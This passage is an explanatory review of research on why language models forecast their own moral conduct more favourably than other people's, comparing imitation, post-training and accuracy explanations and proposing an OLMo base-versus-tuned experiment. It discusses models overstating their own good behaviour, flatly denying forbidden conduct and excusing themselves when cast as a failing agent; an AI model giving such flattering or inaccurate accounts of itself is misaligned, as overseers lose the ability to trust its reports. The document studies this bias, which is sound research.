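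The comparison can't show whether post-training created the gap, because all four variants had been through it. The researchers did not test a base model, saying their method needs a model that reliably follows instructions. They conclude only that post-training "may contribute" to the pattern.

The four variants do have something in common, which a second line of research helps to bring out. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*, argue that a model's unprompted answers mix what is typical with what is ideal. They asked models for the average value of something, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day, and for its ideal value. In a third prompt, they asked for the first number that came to mind. An earlier version of the paper, *Exploring Value Biases* (2024), defines a measure equivalent to this one:

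pull = (average − first number) / (average − ideal)

A pull of 0 means the first number equals the average, and a pull of 1 means it equals the ideal. In one run, GPT-4 gave 3.5 hours of television as the average and 2 as the ideal. Its first number was 2.5, so the pull was (3.5 − 2.5) / (3.5 − 2) = 0.67.

The same calculation works for whistle-blowing, with the forecast about people as the average, the judgement of what is right as the ideal, and the self-forecast as the first number. The pulls for the four OLMo variants are 0.85, 1.00, 0.75 and 0.57. The variant with a pull of 0.85 is the one with the reversed gap. It called reporting right only 58% of the time, less often than it expected people to report, so following its moral judgement lowered its self-forecast. In all four variants, the self-forecast is closer to the judgement of what is right than to the forecast about people.

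The original evidence for the pull toward the ideal is uneven. In the 2024 version, GPT-4's first number fell on the ideal side of the average for 24 of 36 questions (p = .033). But 32 of the 36 answers averaged between 2 and 6, including 3.7 calories a day and 3.2 hours of sleep a night, so GPT-4 often seems to have produced a small number regardless of the question. Because the ideal was below the average for 30 of the 36 questions, a program that always answered 3 would have landed on the ideal side 26 times, more often than GPT-4 did.

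An experiment with an invented hobby, "glubbing", is more convincing. Sivaprasad and colleagues gave the model the weekly glubbing hours of 100 people, which averaged about 45, with a grade for each. High hours earned the best grades in one version, and low hours did in another. The model's estimate of the average stayed close to the true figure, but its first number moved towards the hours with the best grades. This shows that a model can pick up an ideal from a prompt and lean towards it without being asked to.

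The project's web page, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), reports the same pull across 500 concepts and 15 models, and says it grows with model size and post-training. The growth with post-training supports the post-training explanation. But if post-training only strengthens the pull, some of it was presumably there already, as the imitation explanation implies. The page lists the origin of the ideals as an open question and says the team has separated the possible sources "only coarsely so far".

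These questions were also about people in general, so the pull should make forecasts about others too favourable as well. It can create a self-other gap only if it is stronger when the question is about "you". That would make sense, because a model has read many statistics about people and few or none about itself, but Sivaprasad and colleagues didn't test this.

Post-training could also widen the measured gap without changing a model's moral leanings. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that these models can state how likely various outcomes are but can't produce the outcomes in those proportions, and traced the failure to post-training aimed at following instructions. Suppose a model leans 70% towards saying that it would report a crime and 45% towards saying that people would. If it answered in those proportions, repeated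 questions would show a gap of 25 points. If it always gave its likelier answer, the gap would be 100 points. This could have inflated the gap in the whistle-blowing study, though not the one in Blandfort and Pawar's.

### Copying how people write

The imitation explanation assumes that human writing portrays "I" more favorably than "they". People do predict their own behavior more favorably than other people's, but most text is not prediction. Web text also contains confessions, apologies and requests for advice from people who think they behaved badly. Nobody seems to have measured whether flattering or unflattering first-person writing is more common, so the assumption is plausible but unproven.

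Models associate themselves with good things. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, gave models a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and had them write one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, after each. GPT-4o showed no reliable preference for its own name when it was not told who it was. When told it was ChatGPT, it favoured GPT over Gemini in 94% of its choices, and when told it was Gemini, it favoured GPT in 0.2%. Even without an assigned identity, GPT-4o and Gemini paired words such as "me" with good words and words such as "them" with bad ones.

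The preference followed a false identity as readily as a true one, so it can't come from what the model knows about its own record. This counts against accuracy as an explanation, at least for this kind of favouritism. Imitation and post-training both remain possible, because people also associate themselves with good things, and developers train models to speak as good assistants. Word associations are also different from predictions of conduct. In more realistic tasks, such as rating a job candidate who had praised one model and dismissed another, the models usually favoured the side matching their assigned identity, but often by less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

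*Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (Li, Wu and colleagues, April 2026) tested language models for a related human habit, actor-observer asymmetry, the tendency to blame circumstances for one's own failures and character for other people's. The researchers had GPT-5.1 write 200 records of failed tasks in which the cause was deliberately unclear. Half involved an AI agent and a human user, and half involved two AI agents. Six models judged whether the fault in each record lay with the agent or elsewhere, once in the role of the agent that had failed and once as an outside auditor. The table gives the average share of records in which the models blamed the agent.

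| Who else was involved | Judging as the agent (%) | Judging as an auditor (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human user | 78 | 93 | −15 |
| Another AI agent | 39 | 59 | −20 |

In this test, the models were easier on the agent when they played it. Li and colleagues say that models inherit such biases from the human text they learn from, but they cite other papers for this and don't test it. A test would need base models, and all six of theirs had been through post-training. Li and colleagues also cite a 2006 meta-analysis by the psychologist Bertram Malle, which found almost no actor-observer asymmetry in people overall but did find one for negative events such as failures.

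Part of the result fits post-training better than imitation of people. Models playing the agent blamed the agent twice as often when the other party was a human user, and GPT-5.1 blamed the agent in 95% of those records. An assistant trained to please its users might take the blame more readily than people usually do after failing at a task.

The test also differs from a test of self-knowledge. No model was judging its own work, since GPT-5.1 had written all the records and a prompt assigned the roles. In a later experiment, which used failures with known causes, the prompts cast the model as a "defensive" executor or a "critical" observer, so the instructions called for some of the asymmetry. The models also explained failures rather than predicting them.

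*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* found another double standard that models share with people. When asked whether a man or a woman at a hospital was the doctor, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet used the fact that more doctors are men, much as human participants did. They then condemned a person who had reasoned the same way, more strongly than humans did. A model that only copied people should be about as hypocritical as they are. The difference suggests that something else adds to the effect, possibly post-training that penalises stereotypes, but testing two deployed models can't identify the cause.

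Blandfort and Pawar propose a different kind of copying, in which models learn a shared picture of how AI assistants behave from text about such assistants, and use it to answer questions about themselves. This would explain why different models describe themselves alike, and why their answers fit other models' behaviour nearly as well as their own. It doesn't by itself explain why "you" gets a more flattering answer than "capable AI agents in general". Perhaps models associate "you" with developers' descriptions of careful assistants, and "AI agents" with news and fiction about machines that misbehave. Blandfort and Pawar did not test this.

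One of their results doesn't fit well with the simplest version of imitation. The flat denials on PropensityBench also covered other named models, so models weren't lenient only toward themselves. They could instead have copied people's habit of judging an individual more kindly than a group.

### An experiment that could separate them

Researchers could give one model the same moral situations in the first and third person, before and after post-training, and then measure what the model does. OLMo would suit this well because the Allen Institute for AI publishes both base and tuned versions.

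A base model may not answer questions reliably, but it can continue a story. The researchers could write "I saw my best friend climb out of a broken window with a television", and a matching sentence about "she" and "her best friend". For each story, they would compare the probabilities the model assigns to two continuations, one in which the witness calls the police and one in which the witness says nothing. Reading the probabilities directly would also avoid the problem of models that always give their likelier answer. The tuned model would get the same stories, followed by direct questions about itself, a named person, people in general and AI assistants in general. It would answer the question about "you" once as itself and once as an ordinary person.

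To measure behaviour, the researchers would need to know how often the tuned model reports fraud it finds while working, and how often people in a comparable job do the same. The human rate would be harder to measure, so they might start with acts that are easy to measure in people, such as giving away part of a fee.

| What the researchers would look at | Imitation predicts | Post-training predicts | Accuracy predicts |
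|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between "I" and "she" in the base model | Clear gap | Little or none | Little or none |
| Change in the gap after post-training | Little | Large increase | Matches the change in behaviour |
| Tuned model speaking as an ordinary person | Gap remains | Gap mostly disappears | Gap disappears |
| Forbidden conduct | No special effect | Widest gap, often flat denial | Denial only where behaviour is also zero |
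| Gap left after subtracting the real difference | Clear gap | Clear gap | None |

The results would probably show a mixture of sources, and the design would let researchers estimate the share from each. Suppose the base model's probability of reporting the burglar is 8 points higher for "I" than for "she". After post-training, the model predicts a 90% chance that it would report the burglar and a 50% chance that people would, while the measured rates are 75% and 50%. Of the 40-point gap between the predictions, 25 points are a real difference and 15 are the model's error about itself. About 8 of those 15 points could be inherited from human text, which would leave about 7 for post-training. This estimate is rough because continuing a story and answering a question may not put the gap on the same scale.

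Recent base models would complicate the first row of the table. Web text now includes many conversations with chatbots, so a model may have learned how a well-behaved assistant talks before its post-training begins. A gap in such a model could come from imitating other assistants but be mistaken for imitation of people. Repeating the test on a base model trained only on text from before late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, would help tell the two apart.
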